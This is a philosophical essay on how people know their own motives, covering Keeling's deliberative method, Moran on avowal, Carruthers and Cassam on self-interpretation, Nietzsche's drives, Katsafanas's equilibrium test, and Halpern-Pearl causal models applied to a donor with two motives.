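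Sophie Keeling's *Knowing Our Reasons* (2018) explains more exactly how people answer questions about their reasons. When asked why she believes it will rain, a person considers what justifies that belief, thinks of the grey clouds, and gives them as her reason. Keeling contrasts this with a method she constructs from remarks by Matthew Boyle, in which the person would reopen the question of whether it will rain. She argues that if people used that method, they would sometimes change their minds when asked for their reasons, and sometimes reply only that it will rain. In fact, they almost always offer a reason.

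The person cannot be inferring that the clouds are her reason just from their being a good one, because people often overlook good reasons. Following Lucy O'Brien, Keeling suggests that someone who takes the clouds to be a good reason is aware of doing so in the way an agent is aware of her own actions. Keeling also holds that something can be a person's reason only if she is prepared to treat it as a good one. So when she decides what to count as a good reason, she also helps determine what her own reasons are.

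This gives her knowledge only if the reasons she cites are usually the ones her belief depends on. Keeling thinks they are, because those reasons tend to come to mind most easily. She may have consciously reasoned from them before, she probably thinks them weighty, and their continuing influence on her thinking may make them easier to recall. Keeling acknowledges that this is an empirical claim. The appeal to weight seems the weakest part of it, since a person defending her choice to a friend may think first of whatever would persuade him.

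The method also identifies only the reason a person has now. Ten years later the social worker may correctly say that she does the job to help people, although she entered the profession mainly because a friend had. Deliberating may even change the attitude she is trying to report. Lisa Bortolotti's *The Epistemic Benefits of Reason Giving* cites psychological evidence suggesting that people who deliberate about an attitude or justify it go on to report attitudes that conflict with their earlier attitudes or later behaviour. Moran can reply that these people have made up their minds afresh. But a new attitude that does not last is a poor guide to what moved them before or what will move them next.

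The woman who signed the petition seems to be a counterexample to Keeling's account. If she had considered only what justified signing, she would have cited the dangerous crossing and left out the promoter, whose record she knew did not justify signing. Keeling could reply that the promoter's record was a cause of her signing but not a reason for which she signed. But she had his record in mind when she signed, and she can say so. If this does not count as knowing one of her reasons, people know more about why they act than Keeling's method can explain.

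### Why the reason looked good

Even if the method works perfectly and the trainee correctly reports that she is training to help families in trouble, a drive may have made this seem such a good reason. Keeling's method relies on whatever comes to mind most easily, and a drive can affect that. The trainee thinks at once of a mother who cannot cope. She hardly considers a research post that might help many more families, because the work sounds dull. Her drive to take charge may have caused both reactions.

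If the drive was already making such families vivid to her when she chose the career, the drive helps her answer correctly. She acted on the thought of their need, and the same thought comes to mind when a friend asks. But she does not mention the drive in her answer, and she will not discover it by thinking harder about the families.

Keeling would not be surprised by this, because she claims only that people have special access to their motivating reasons, not to everything that causes an attitude. One of her examples is a person who prefers a branded yogurt to the supermarket's because its advertising made it look like something sophisticated people eat. Keeling says that if the person explained her preference this way, others would think something was wrong with it, even if the explanation was true. They expect her to talk about the flavour. Similarly, someone may believe it will rain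 partly because she wants rain for her garden, but she is supposed to cite the clouds.

Keeling thinks these expectations reflect a real obligation to know one's reasons and to give them when explaining oneself. In *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, she argues that this obligation helps explain confabulation, the sincere giving of false or ungrounded explanations. People confabulate, on her account, because they want to have met the obligation. If so, people have a motive for giving reasons, and it can lead them to come up with a reason when they had none.

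Deciding escapes the regress in one respect. When the trainee resolves to carry on for the families' sake, she is making a decision, not reporting what she found by examining her mind, so there is no report for a further examination to check. A sceptic who asks how she knows that this is her reason has mistaken a decision for an observation. But he can still ask why the families' need impressed her so much. She cannot answer that by deciding, and if she introspects, a motive may influence what she finds.

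### An attitude learned from a therapist

Moran discusses cases in which making up one's mind does not reveal what one feels. In one, a woman in therapy learns that she feels betrayed by a family member, convinced by her therapist's interpretations and her own view of the evidence. Yet when she asks herself whether the person really betrayed her, she thinks not, or cannot settle the question. In Moran's terms, she can attribute the attitude to herself but cannot avow it, because avowing it would mean endorsing the judgement that the person betrayed her.

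Moran argues that no amount of evidence would be enough for her. He imagines someone who knows her own attitudes instantly and with certainty, including whatever her dreams and passing thoughts reveal, but who cannot avow them. She would be like a mind-reader reading her own mind. If someone persuaded her that she had no grounds for feeling betrayed, she could still say that this had no bearing on whether she felt betrayed. Moran thinks that therapy aims instead for her view of what the other person did to affect what she feels about him.

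Moran is right that this patient lacks something important, but she may still know her motive. Suppose she misses a family dinner because she feels betrayed, and says so. She understands why she stayed away better than another patient who stayed away for the same reason but sincerely says she was tired. Being able to endorse an attitude matters for a person's relation to herself, but she can know that the attitude moved her without being able to endorse it.

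Moran accepts that people can learn about their attitudes from evidence. He also insists that avowal and attribution are two ways of knowing about the same attitudes, since otherwise the patient's denial that anyone betrayed her would not conflict with her feeling of betrayal. So he need not deny that the trainee has a drive to take charge, but he must grant that she cannot discover it by asking whether social work is worth doing.

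### Interpreting oneself

Ryle thought that a person learns about herself in much the same way as she learns about other people. She has more evidence about herself, because she is present at everything she does and can overhear what she silently says to herself. But in *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle says that an impartial and discerning observer may still be a better judge of her main motives than she is. A vain man, for example, is often the last person to recognise that he is vain.

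Peter Carruthers defends a modern version of this idea in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). He thinks that people have a single mental faculty for attributing attitudes, which evolved for understanding others and which they also apply to themselves. The faculty has direct access only to sensory information, such as what a person sees and hears, her bodily feelings, her mental images and her inner speech. It has to interpret this information to work out most of her attitudes. When the words "I must do something for these people" go through the trainee's head, they are evidence from which the faculty infers that she has decided, not the decision itself. The interpretation is usually too quick for her to notice, so she seems to know her decision directly.

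Carruthers relies heavily on experiments in which people confabulate without realising it. Such errors are easy to understand if people always interpret themselves and sometimes do it badly. But they do not show that people never have another way of knowing their reasons. When a person has reasons, she might know them by deciding, and when she has none, she might resort to interpretation.

Quassim Cassam also thinks that people know many of their attitudes by inference, but he gives more attention to inferences they can make consciously. A person might infer that she wants another child from what she imagines, what she feels when she gives away baby clothes, and how she behaves around other people's children. Cassam doubts that people can generally find out what they want by asking what they ought to want, because people are not very rational and what they ought to want is often the harder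 question. Keeling replies that her method replaces a hard question with an easier one, as people often do. The trainee may well find it easier to say what is good about social work than to trace the causes of her choice. But Keeling also notes that mental shortcuts sometimes make people less accurate.

Cassam gives another example, a conspiracy theorist called Oliver. Oliver can give many reasons for his theory, and they may be the considerations that persuade him. But his gullibility may explain more about why he believes it. Drives can similarly explain why certain considerations carried so much weight with an agent, so a list of those considerations does not fully explain the action.

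An interpreter has evidence that could reveal the trainee's drive. On placements she is delighted when clients take her advice, and a little annoyed when one solves a problem without consulting her. When she imagines her future work, she pictures people following her instructions. She also turned down the research post. No single piece of this evidence proves much, but a colleague who saw all of it might begin to wonder about her motives.

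She could make mistakes at several stages. She may remember the grateful clients and forget the one who managed without her. She may call her behaviour "caring" when an outsider would call it "controlling". Her inner speech is not neutral evidence either, because someone who likes to think of herself as kind may say kind things to herself and then take them as proof of her kindness.

### Nietzsche and the shared vocabulary of motives

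Riccardi's *Inner opacity. Nietzsche on Introspection and Agency* attributes a similar theory to Nietzsche, in which self-knowledge developed together with the ability to read other minds. Nietzsche suggests in *Daybreak* that an animal learns to look at itself by noticing how it affects other animals. Early human beings were weak and needed one another's help, so they had to be able to tell others what they felt and thought. For this they needed a common vocabulary, which each person also came to use in thinking about her own mind.

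Riccardi thinks this vocabulary misleads people in two ways. It mostly has words for extreme states, such as anger and joy, so people overlook the milder processes that go on most of the time. Along with the words, people also learn a theory about which states cause which actions, and they see their own actions through it. A man who fetches a beer says he did it because he wanted one, and he thinks of this want as a single, simple cause. According to Nietzsche, it was the product of many drives, some of which opposed each other.

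Careful deliberation does not solve the problem. In a passage of *Daybreak* that Riccardi discusses, Nietzsche contrasts the consequences people compare when they deliberate with the motives that often determine what they do. These include habit, laziness, a slight push from someone they love or fear, and a trivial event that excites the imagination. People do not notice the struggle between these motives, so they do not learn which one prevailed. The trainee may have compared salaries and prospects for weeks but applied because of something her sister said at lunch.

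The story about origins does not show that self-knowledge is unreliable now. An ability that people first used on others could have become much more accurate when they applied it to themselves, if only because they had more evidence. Riccardi also reports André Itaparica's objection that Nietzsche's remarks about animals may concern only one kind of self-knowledge. An animal presumably does not need to read minds to feel that its leg hurts. Riccardi replies that being aware of a pain is different from knowing one's own mind in the full sense.

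Riccardi concedes that the points about vocabulary are hardly enough to establish such a sceptical view, and the case depends mainly on Nietzsche's much more controversial claim that drives, not conscious motives, cause actions. If that claim were true, and people could describe themselves only in terms of conscious motives, interpretation would do no better than introspection. But vocabularies can improve, and the trainee could learn to explain her own conduct by her drives, as Nietzsche explained other people's.

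Deciding escapes the regress in a way that interpretation does not, because interpretation yields a judgement about one's motives, and another motive may have distorted that judgement. But a person who interprets herself can check the result by means other than introspection. If Carruthers is right, she uses the same faculty to understand herself and others. The trainee could therefore test her interpretation by asking what she would think of a colleague who had done and said the same things. She has much less interest in thinking well of the colleague, so if the two verdicts differ, she has reason to re-examine her verdict on herself. The test will not help if she has already left the awkward incidents out of her account.

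Keeling thinks that deciding and interpreting are partly compatible. She accepts that the unconscious processing behind self-knowledge resembles the processing behind knowledge of other people, but she denies that the person herself has to interpret anything. Similarly, someone who sees a chair does not have to work out its shape from the light reaching her eyes, although her visual system does. This compromise is sensible, but it does not make the trainee's answer any more reliable, because errors in the unconscious processing would affect the answer however directly it came to her.

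### A drive she would disown

If the trainee asks herself what speaks for social work, she will not answer that it would let her run other people's lives. Someone who thinks that people know their reasons by deciding on them should therefore say that this was not one of her reasons. Keeling has to say so, because she argues that a person is always in a position to know her motivating reasons. If the trainee could not discover the drive by reflecting on what justifies her choice, then it was not a reason for which she chose. In later work Keeling suggests that believing something for a reason may be even more closely tied to self-ascription than simply believing it. The drawback of denying that the drive was one of the trainee's reasons is that a person could then know all her reasons and still have little idea why they moved her.

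Deciding becomes important again once she learns about the drive in some other way. She might conclude that she is a controlling person and will inevitably take over her clients' lives. Moran, following Jean-Paul Sartre, discusses a gambler who makes a similar mistake about his resolution to stop. He treats the resolution as a fact about himself that will keep him away from the tables, but it is only as strong as his commitment to his reasons for stopping. Likewise, the trainee's past behaviour may help her predict that she will want to take over, but she still has to decide whether to do it.

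Someone who thinks that people interpret themselves can treat the social worker's supposed drive to take charge of people as one hypothesis among others. That she would disown the drive does not count against the hypothesis, though it gives her a motive for dismissing it too quickly. Much of the evidence will fit either explanation, because both a wish to help people and a wish to take charge of them may lead someone to work late and enjoy giving good advice. Her reaction when a client ignores her advice and does well is more revealing. Pleasure suggests that she wanted to help, while resentment would suggest that she wanted to be in charge. Even a clear pattern of resentment would show only that she has the drive, not that it led her to choose social work. It also would not show whether she would still approve of her choice if she knew that the drive had led to it.

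## What the agent would approve of if she knew more

The trainee has never wondered whether she would still approve of becoming a social worker if she learned that a drive to take charge of people had helped cause her choice. The question may still have an answer. It can already be true that the discovery would appal her, or that it would not bother her, just as a vase can be fragile although nobody has ever dropped it. If what matters about an action is how the agent would regard it if she knew more, then what matters does not depend on her ever learning more, and she does not have to complete a series of checks first.

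This reply to the regress uses a counterfactual model of the agent, which describes how she would judge or act if some fact about her were different. In this case, the model describes her as knowing more about her motives while having the same motives.

### Katsafanas's test

In *Autonomy, Character, and Self-Understanding*, Katsafanas proposes a test for when a person's character makes her less autonomous, meaning less able to determine her actions by her own conscious choices. Suppose a woman does something and thinks that some consideration justifies it. Now imagine that she knew more about the particular ways her traits and attitudes affect how that consideration looks to her. Her character has compromised her autonomy if, and only if, she would then no longer think that the consideration justified the action.

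The father who loves his daughter passes this test. He might give up a day's pay to see her as a tree in the school play, and knowing that love makes the occasion seem important does not weaken his reason for going. The boy at the campsite fails it. He takes the rustling leaves as a reason to run until he realises that it is only the wind and that he hears a threat because he is afraid. On Katsafanas's account, the boy may still feel uneasy at every rustle, but running now seems absurd to him.

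Love and fear both affect what a person notices, and neither the father nor the boy chose his feeling. The difference is that fear could make running look reasonable only while the boy did not know how it was affecting him. Katsafanas concludes that a trait can influence a person's choices without making them any less her own. He compares character with circumstances. A farmer on stony ground has a harder time than one in a fertile valley but is no less autonomous, and the same is true of a bad-tempered man who has to struggle to control himself.

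Only knowledge of the agent's own traits and attitudes is relevant to the test. A doctor who prescribes a drug might change her mind if she knew that the patient was allergic to it, but her character had nothing to do with the mistake. If facts like the allergy were relevant, only an omniscient person could be autonomous. Passing the test is not enough for autonomy. A shoplifter may understand himself perfectly and still think that his need for cash justifies the theft, and a Kantian could deny that he is autonomous for reasons other than a lack of self-knowledge.

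The leaves example mixes two discoveries. The boy learns that fear is affecting what he hears, and he also learns a fact about the woods, that the noise is only the wind. If he had learned only about his fear, he ought to have trusted his impression less, and perhaps fetched a torch, but he could not have ruled out a bear. The test still gives a sensible result in that case, since the rustling alone would no longer seem a good enough reason to run.

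This test concerns the agent's reason, while equilibrium concerns her approval of the action, so she can meet one condition without the other. Suppose the boy ran to his tent and went to sleep. He no longer thinks the rustling was a reason to go, so he fails the test. But he was in equilibrium, because he had to be up at six and is glad he went.

Approving of an action also differs from approving of its motive. Silk, in a review of *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics*, Katsafanas's 2013 book on his theory of action, points out that a person may endorse an action and reject what caused it. Someone who lived up to Nietzsche's ideal of affirming everything in her life might endorse an action that came from *ressentiment*, a festering resentment, while still rejecting the *ressentiment*. The trainee could similarly find her drive ugly and be glad that it took her into social work. Silk wants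 Katsafanas to say more about what he means by approval. This seems fair, because the current definition allows a person to be in equilibrium while thoroughly ashamed of her motives.

### Being in equilibrium and knowing it

The father did not have to examine his motives to be in equilibrium, but equilibrium is not self-knowledge. The trainee could be quite wrong about why she chose social work and still be in equilibrium, if learning the truth would not bother her. In his essay on self-conscious agency, Katsafanas says that ignorance matters only if removing it would change the agent's attitude to her action. That may reassure someone who worries that her motives would discredit what she did, but it does not help someone who simply wants to know what her motives were.

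We could apply the same counterfactual to beliefs about motives, as in the regress argument, which has the condition that the agent would still hold a judgement if she knew more. But people can also keep a false belief after learning more. A man thinks that he gave to a hospital out of generosity, and thinks so because his mother always told him he was generous. If he learned where the belief came from, he might conclude that his mother was a good judge of character and keep the belief, even if it was false.

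To know that she is in equilibrium, the trainee needs evidence about how she would react. The most direct way to get it is to learn her motives and see how she does react, as the irascible driver did. This works only if what she learns is true, so somebody first has to find out what moved her. If a persuasive colleague convinced her that she wanted to dominate her clients when she didn't, her horror would not show that she had been in disequilibrium. One discovery that turns her against her choice seems enough to show disequilibrium, but her approval may survive five discoveries and still fail at the sixth.

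She could instead imagine making the discovery and ask herself whether she would mind. Her answer is a prediction made while the drive still affects how things look to her. A woman who enjoys being in charge may find it easy to imagine not minding. Her past judgements of other people are probably better evidence. If she once despised a manager for forcing help on people who had not asked for it, she has some reason to expect that she would disapprove of it in herself. It would also help to know how she took earlier unwelcome news about her character. None of this is conclusive, and she could misremember it or interpret it to suit herself. But it is ordinary evidence, and she can use it without an endless series of introspective judgements.

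### A verdict that keeps changing

The definition of equilibrium mentions "further knowledge" without specifying how much. The amount matters for some people, whose approval could still change as they learn more, but it hardly matters for the boy. Once he knows that he is hearing the wind, learning that he has always been timid, or that he gets his timidity from his uncle, would not make the leaves threatening again.

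A man works every weekend because he wants to be head of his department. He approves of this and calls it ambition. Then he learns that the ambition comes from envy of his brother, who runs a larger department elsewhere, and his pursuit of the job disgusts him. Later he learns that the disgust came from guilt, because his parents had taught him that it is wicked to want to outdo anyone. He rejected that teaching long ago, so he dismisses the guilt and again approves of working weekends.

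Before he learned any of this, he seems to fit the definitions of both equilibrium and disequilibrium, which were supposed to exclude each other. If he had learned only about the envy, he would have stopped approving, which suggests disequilibrium. But if he had also learned about the guilt, he would have gone on approving, which suggests equilibrium.

It would be too strict to require that his approval survive any new fact about his motives, taken alone. He would fail that test because of the envy, but part of the truth can mislead. Suppose a woman gives money to a food bank, and someone tells her, correctly, that she wanted to impress her neighbour. She begins to think badly of the gift, because she isn't told that the wish was slight and that she had decided on the gift a week before she met the neighbour. Almost nobody would be in equilibrium under this test, since a well-chosen part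 of the truth could upset almost anyone's approval.

Silk reads Katsafanas as requiring approval "given complete information" about the action's etiology. This handles the food bank case, because the woman would know all the causes of her action. It works less well for the ambitious man. His guilt caused the disgust he felt when he learned about the envy, but it did not help cause his weekends at work. Complete information about the etiology of those weekends would therefore include the envy but not the guilt, and he would disapprove. He would count as being in disequilibrium because of a reaction he himself rejects.

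To avoid this, the man in the counterfactual must also know the motives behind his informed reaction. But he would react to that knowledge too, and that reaction would have its own motives, so the regress returns inside the counterfactual. It is less damaging there because nobody has to carry out the checks, but there still has to be a fact about what their results would be.

Complete information about an action's motives may also not exist if, as Nietzsche seems to have thought, one can always distinguish them more finely. This is perhaps less of a problem than it sounds. Someone could divide the man's envy into envy of his brother's salary and envy of his brother's title, but the distinction probably would not change the man's mind about anything.

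A third possibility is to ask where his verdicts would end up if he kept learning. If 1 stands for approval and 0 for disapproval, his verdicts so far run 1, 0, 1. If every later verdict would be 1, the sequence has a limit, and it seems reasonable to say that he was in equilibrium all along, despite the one disapproval. But he might next discover that he dismissed the guilt because it was getting in the way of his promotion, disapprove again, and then find something suspicious about that disapproval. If the sequence alternates between 1 and 0 forever, it has no limit, and he would never settle on a verdict.

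Even a man who does settle on a view might have settled on a different one if he had learned the same facts in another order. If the ambitious man had heard about his guilt first, he would have been ready for it, and the news about his brother might never have disgusted him. This matters because the difference may last. A man who has spent a year disgusted with himself may come to care less about promotion, and then he will judge his old weekends by different standards.

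Someone whose verdict never settles, or depends on the order of his discoveries, is probably best described as neither in equilibrium nor in disequilibrium. Katsafanas describes disunity as a conflict between a person's attitude to his action as he takes it to be and his attitude to the action as it is. This assumes he has a single attitude to the action as it is. The ambitious man may have two, because he admires the effort and despises the envy, and which attitude prevails depends on which fact he learned last. More self-knowledge may not resolve this conflict, because ignorance is not its main cause.

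The boy's verdict is more stable because his discovery concerns a danger, which he can check for with a torch. The ambitious man has to decide how much his envy matters, and he can't settle that by looking. So when a motive has distorted someone's view of the facts, it is easiest to tell what he would approve of if he knew more. When a discovery changes only how he feels about his motives, it is much less clear that there is an answer.

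### When learning changes the person

A philosopher commits what Robert Shope called the conditional fallacy when he defines something by what would happen under a certain condition, and overlooks that bringing about the condition would change the thing he is defining. For example, suppose he defines a roll of film as unexposed if it would prove unexposed when someone opened the tin in daylight and looked. The definition fails because opening the tin exposes the film.

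The same objection applies to equilibrium. A mother sings to her baby every night without thinking about why. Then a friend explains that she sings partly to calm herself. The mother doesn't object to this motive, but from then on she listens to herself, the singing feels like a technique, and she starts to find it a little foolish. According to the definition, she was in disequilibrium all along. It would be more accurate to say that she was at peace with her motives until her friend made her self-conscious about them.

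The opposite error is also possible. A proud man who hears something humiliating about his motives may respond by defending everything he has done. He would still approve of his action after learning why he did it, but only because the news had made him defensive.

Katsafanas cannot exclude every change that knowledge would bring about, because his test relies on one. The boy stops seeing a reason to run when he learns about his fear. Katsafanas needs a way to distinguish changes of view that the new information justifies from those that are only side effects of receiving it.

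Defenders of similar theories often treat the informed person as an adviser. On this view, the mother who knows her motive should judge what she did before she knew it, rather than what she does now. She may well say that it was a lovely thing to do and that she wishes she could still do it the same way. This reply handles her case well, but it doesn't help with the proud man, who will be just as defensive about his earlier self. Excluding him would require adding that the adviser must be calm and candid. That is sensible, but equilibrium then depends on more than knowledge, and someone has to specify which states of mind make a person a good judge of herself.

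Alternatively, we could treat the counterfactual as evidence of a condition the agent is already in. A fragile vase packed in straw would not break if someone dropped it, but it is still fragile. Similarly, equilibrium might be a fit between a person's motives and her present values, and her reaction to learning more would usually, but not always, reveal whether they fit. The mother's embarrassment and the proud man's defiance would then both be misleading. This looks like the better reply, but anyone who uses it has to explain which values are the agent's own without merely saying that they are the ones she would approve of if she knew more.

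### A fully informed stranger

Other philosophers have used counterfactuals about knowledge to explain what is good for a person. According to full-information theories, this is roughly what she would want for herself if she were fully informed. David Sobel and Connie Rosati have criticised these theories, and their objections bear on equilibrium to different degrees.

Sobel doubts that one person could take in everything she would need to compare the lives open to her. She may have to live a life to know what it is like, and some kinds of experience exclude others. A woman who has lived in three cities cannot find out what it is like to spend her whole life in one village and never imagine anything else. She could forget the cities first, but then she would not remember both lives when she compared them.

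This objection is much weaker against equilibrium, which requires far less information. The irascible driver needs to know only how his anger affects him, not what every life is like. A mild version of the problem remains, because some facts about a motive are hard to appreciate from a single point of view. Murdoch's M probably cannot see her daughter-in-law as vulgar and as refreshingly spontaneous at once. But she can remember the first impression while having the second, and that seems to be enough for her purposes.

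Rosati objects that taking in so much information might give a person a different character, and it is not obvious why the wishes of this very different person should have authority over what is good for the actual one. How far this affects equilibrium depends on how much the agent is supposed to learn. If the driver learns a single fact about his temper, he is still recognisably himself, and when he then decides against the horn, he does so by his own standards. But a version of the trainee who knew every motive behind everything she had done since childhood, and every motive behind her reactions to these discoveries, would be a very odd person. The actual trainee could reasonably ask why that person's approval should matter to her.

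If equilibrium depends on what the trainee would think after learning a little more, she has reason to trust her better-informed self, but the next discovery may overturn the verdict. If it depends on what she would think after learning everything, no discovery can overturn the verdict, but she may have changed so much that her present self has no reason to trust it. A defender of Katsafanas can reply that cases like the ambitious man's are unusual, and that most people reach a settled verdict long before they become unrecognisable. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how people react to discoveries about themselves, and the definition doesn't guarantee it.

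### Equilibrium in the theory of action

In *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics*, Katsafanas uses equilibrium to explain the agent's own contribution to producing her action, which he calls agential activity. Robertson (2017), in *Rescuing Nietzsche from Constitutivism*, calls this equilibrium "stable approval". Such approval is supposed to be wholehearted and to show that the agent is psychologically integrated. Critics have replied that a person can be in equilibrium while contributing very little to her action. Most of their objections concern this theory of action more than self-knowledge.

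One objection to Katsafanas's account of agency concerns luck. A gunman's shot goes wide, but the bullet ricochets and hits his target anyway. Learning more about his own motives would not change his approval of the shot, yet the hit was hardly his achievement. This may be a problem for the account, but it raises no difficulty about knowing one's motives, because the luck comes in after the gunman has pulled the trigger.

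Critics also imagine a detached observer, who experiences her thoughts and desires as things that merely happen in her and never engages with them. She approves of the actions that result, and would go on approving however much she learned, so she is in equilibrium. Yet she seems to watch her life rather than direct it. Katsafanas could say that her attitude is not approval, but then he would need to give the fuller account of approval that Silk asked for. Like Moran's imaginary mind-reader, she could know exactly what moves her and still lack something that matters to being an agent.

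The objection about instilled values applies widely, since a person may have got the values by which she judges her actions from a preacher or a politician, and may keep them through wishful thinking. Silk mentions JoJo, a character invented by the philosopher Susan Wolf, who wholeheartedly endorses the sadistic values of his father, a dictator. If JoJo learned that he had a man beaten because he enjoys cruelty, he might approve of the beating as much as before. *Normativity and the Will to Power* describes a more fanciful case, in which powerful economists spray a potion into the air that makes everyone strive only to satisfy their own preferences as much as possible. The paper uses this case to argue that people do not get weighty reasons from an aim just because they cannot escape it. One can imagine a similar potion that also makes people approve of their new motives. They would then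 be in equilibrium, even though someone else had designed both the motives and the approval.

Instilled values do not have to make anyone worse at identifying motives, since JoJo may know well why he had the man beaten. But they matter when a person treats equilibrium as a sign that her ignorance is harmless. A woman whose parents taught her that obedience is the highest virtue might learn that she obeys her husband out of fear and see nothing wrong with it. She is in equilibrium only because she lacks the values that would have made the discovery disturb her.

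If the further knowledge included where her values came from, it would expose some manipulation. A man who learned that his loyalty to a party came from a campaign designed to frighten him might well give it up. But JoJo may know that he got his values from his father, and be grateful. As Robertson explains, Katsafanas thinks that approval alone would allow anything, so he adds that people should assess their values by the will to power, which on his reading is the aim of encountering and overcoming resistance. This standard is a further claim about which values to have, and nobody could arrive at it just by learning more about her own motives.

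If values need assessing as well as motives, where does the assessment stop? Critics argue that requiring people to assess their motives at every level would be too demanding, since a thirsty man can be in full control of drinking a glass of water without any such inquiry. This is not a convincing objection to the definition of equilibrium, because the definition does not require him to inquire into anything. He is in equilibrium if nothing he might learn about his thirst would turn him against drinking, and it is hard to think what would.

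The objection has more force against someone who wants to know that she is in equilibrium. The trainee cannot examine every motive behind her choice, and then every motive behind the examination. But she can start with the motives she would be most ashamed of, and with occasions when her feelings surprised her, such as her annoyance when a client solved a problem without consulting her. If she looks hard there and finds nothing that would change her view of her choice, she has a fairly good reason to think that her unexamined motives would not change it either.

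## What the agent would do without the motive

The trainee may be confident that nothing she could learn about her motives would turn her against social work, and still not know what her motives were. A more direct question is whether she would still have applied without her drive to take charge. If she would have stayed in insurance, the drive helped cause her choice.

People suspected of a selfish motive often defend themselves by saying "I would have done it anyway." In her case, the defense is that she would have applied without the drive, so the drive had nothing to do with it. Whether this is a good defense depends on how the agent's motives combine, which is easiest to see in a case simple enough to calculate.

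### A donor with two motives

A structural causal model describes a situation with variables and equations. A variable is anything that could have had a different value, such as the strength of a man's sense of duty or whether he gives to charity. An equation specifies how one variable depends on others, and it has a direction. If giving depends on duty, strengthening the man's sense of duty may make him give, but forcing him to give will not strengthen his sense of duty.

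Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a chosen value and leaving every other equation unchanged. This defines exactly what it means to remove a motive and change nothing else.

Suppose a colleague is collecting for a flood appeal, and a man gives her £20. He has two motives for giving: a sense of duty, with strength D = 3, and a wish for a good reputation, with strength R = 2. He gives when D + R ≥ T, where the threshold T represents his reluctance to part with the money. The total is 5 with both motives, 3 with duty alone and 2 with reputation alone.

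| Threshold | Without the wish for reputation | Without duty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Keeps the money | Keeps the money | Both motives are necessary, and neither is sufficient |
| 3 | Gives | Keeps the money | Duty is necessary and sufficient |
| 2 | Gives | Gives | Either motive is sufficient, and neither is necessary |

The last row is a case of overdetermination, in which two or more motives would each be enough alone to produce the action. Each of the man's motives has the same strength in every row, and only his reluctance differs. So even if he knew exactly how strong each motive was, he would not know whether he would have given without one of them unless he also knew the threshold. When people examine their motives, they probably think much less about the threshold than about how strong each motive is.

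Real motives may not simply add together. A man who notices he is about to be praised for his gift may feel less dutiful about giving it. But the simple version, in which they do, is enough to show what is wrong with asking for his real reason.

### Four meanings of "the real reason"

Someone who asks for the donor's real reason may be asking about a contributing motive, which pulled him towards giving; a necessary motive, without which he would not have given; a sufficient motive, which would have made him give by itself; or his strongest motive.

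Duty is the strongest motive at every threshold, but it is not sufficient when the threshold is 4 and not necessary when it is 2. Suppose the threshold is 4 and a cynical colleague says that the man really gave for the sake of his reputation. She may mean that he would not have given without that motive, and she would be right. He replies that he really gave out of duty, and he is also right if he means that duty was the stronger motive. Anyone whose argument assumes that an action has one true motive needs to specify whether that is the strongest motive or one without which the agent would not have acted.

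The woman who signed the petition claimed that admiration was a strong contributing motive. That could be true even if she would have signed without it.

At thresholds 3 and 2, the man can truly say of his wish for reputation, "I would have done it anyway." At 3, the wish made no difference to whether he gave. But at 2, he could say "I would have done it anyway" of duty too. If that showed that a motive played no part, then neither motive did, yet he would have kept his money if he had had neither. People easily miss this mistake because they tend to ask whether they would have acted anyway only about the motive they are ashamed of, and they stop when the answer reassures them.

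### When either motive would have been enough

Lawyers often use a "but-for" test for causes, which counts one event as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. The test fails in cases of overdetermination. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation, the causation of particular events, meant to improve on it. Their definition has original, updated, and modified versions. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) introduced the modified version, which the verdicts below use unless they mention another.

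On that version, a fact or combination of facts C is a cause of E if it meets three conditions:

1. C and E both actually happened.
2. If C had been different in some way, E would not have happened. In working this out, we may hold some other variables at the values they actually had.
3. C contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

Halpern applies this to a forest fire. An arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes a tree, and either alone would have burned the forest down. Under the earlier versions, we can imagine that the lightning never struck. The fire then depends on the match, so the match is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the lightning. Under the modified version, we can't imagine this, because the lightning did strike. Neither event meets the second condition alone, but the two do together, so they are jointly a cause of the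 fire and each is part of a cause.

The donor at threshold 2 is just like the forest. Duty and the wish for reputation jointly caused his gift. On all three versions, the wish for reputation therefore had some causal role, and he would be wrong to deny this. At threshold 4, each motive is a cause by itself on every version.

At threshold 3, the wish for reputation is not even part of a cause under the modified version. Under the earlier versions, it is a cause if duty's pull could have been 1, because the wish would then have tipped the balance. The man's duty was not that weak, which is a reason to prefer the modified version here.

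Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* separates causing from explaining. Lighting one match is a reasonable explanation of a forest fire if either of two matches would have burned down the forest, but not if the fire needed both. By that standard, duty explains the man's gift at threshold 2 but not at threshold 4, even though at 4 he would not have given without duty.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) defines a factor's degree of responsibility as 1/(n + 1), where n is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that factor necessary. If a candidate wins 11–0, five voters would have to switch sides before any remaining vote for the winner was necessary, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each vote for the winner is already necessary, so the degree is 1. At threshold 2, each of the donor's motives would get 1/2, because taking away either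 would make the other necessary. Duty is the stronger motive but gets the same score as reputation, so the score does not measure a motive's strength.

### A motive that was waiting its turn

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Philosophers call this preemption. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, just as the forest would have burned without the lightning, but Billy's rock never touched the bottle.

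Motives can work like this too. Suppose duty makes a man reach for his wallet at once. Only duty is active, but without it he would have noticed his manager watching and given for the sake of his reputation. The modified definition correctly counts duty as a cause, because if we take away duty and hold fixed that he never noticed the manager, he keeps his money.

Whether he would have given anyway has the same answer here as in a case of overdetermination, so telling the two cases apart requires knowing how the gift came about. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) observes that the exact meanings of "preemption" and "overdetermination" tend to remain elusive. He defines both with structural equations, then argues that the two main theories in Halpern and Pearl's tradition violate a principle that theories of causation ought to respect.

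The verdict also depends on which variables the model includes. Halpern shows that if we add variables for whether the fire came from the match alone, the lightning alone or both, the match and the lightning each become causes, not just parts of one. If we add only a variable for "the match alone", the lightning becomes the sole cause. He considers this a virtue, since the variables in a model should reflect what we care about. But it could be a serious problem for self-knowledge, because a man who cares mainly about whether he acted from duty could include just the variable that makes duty the only cause of his gift, and still calculate correctly.

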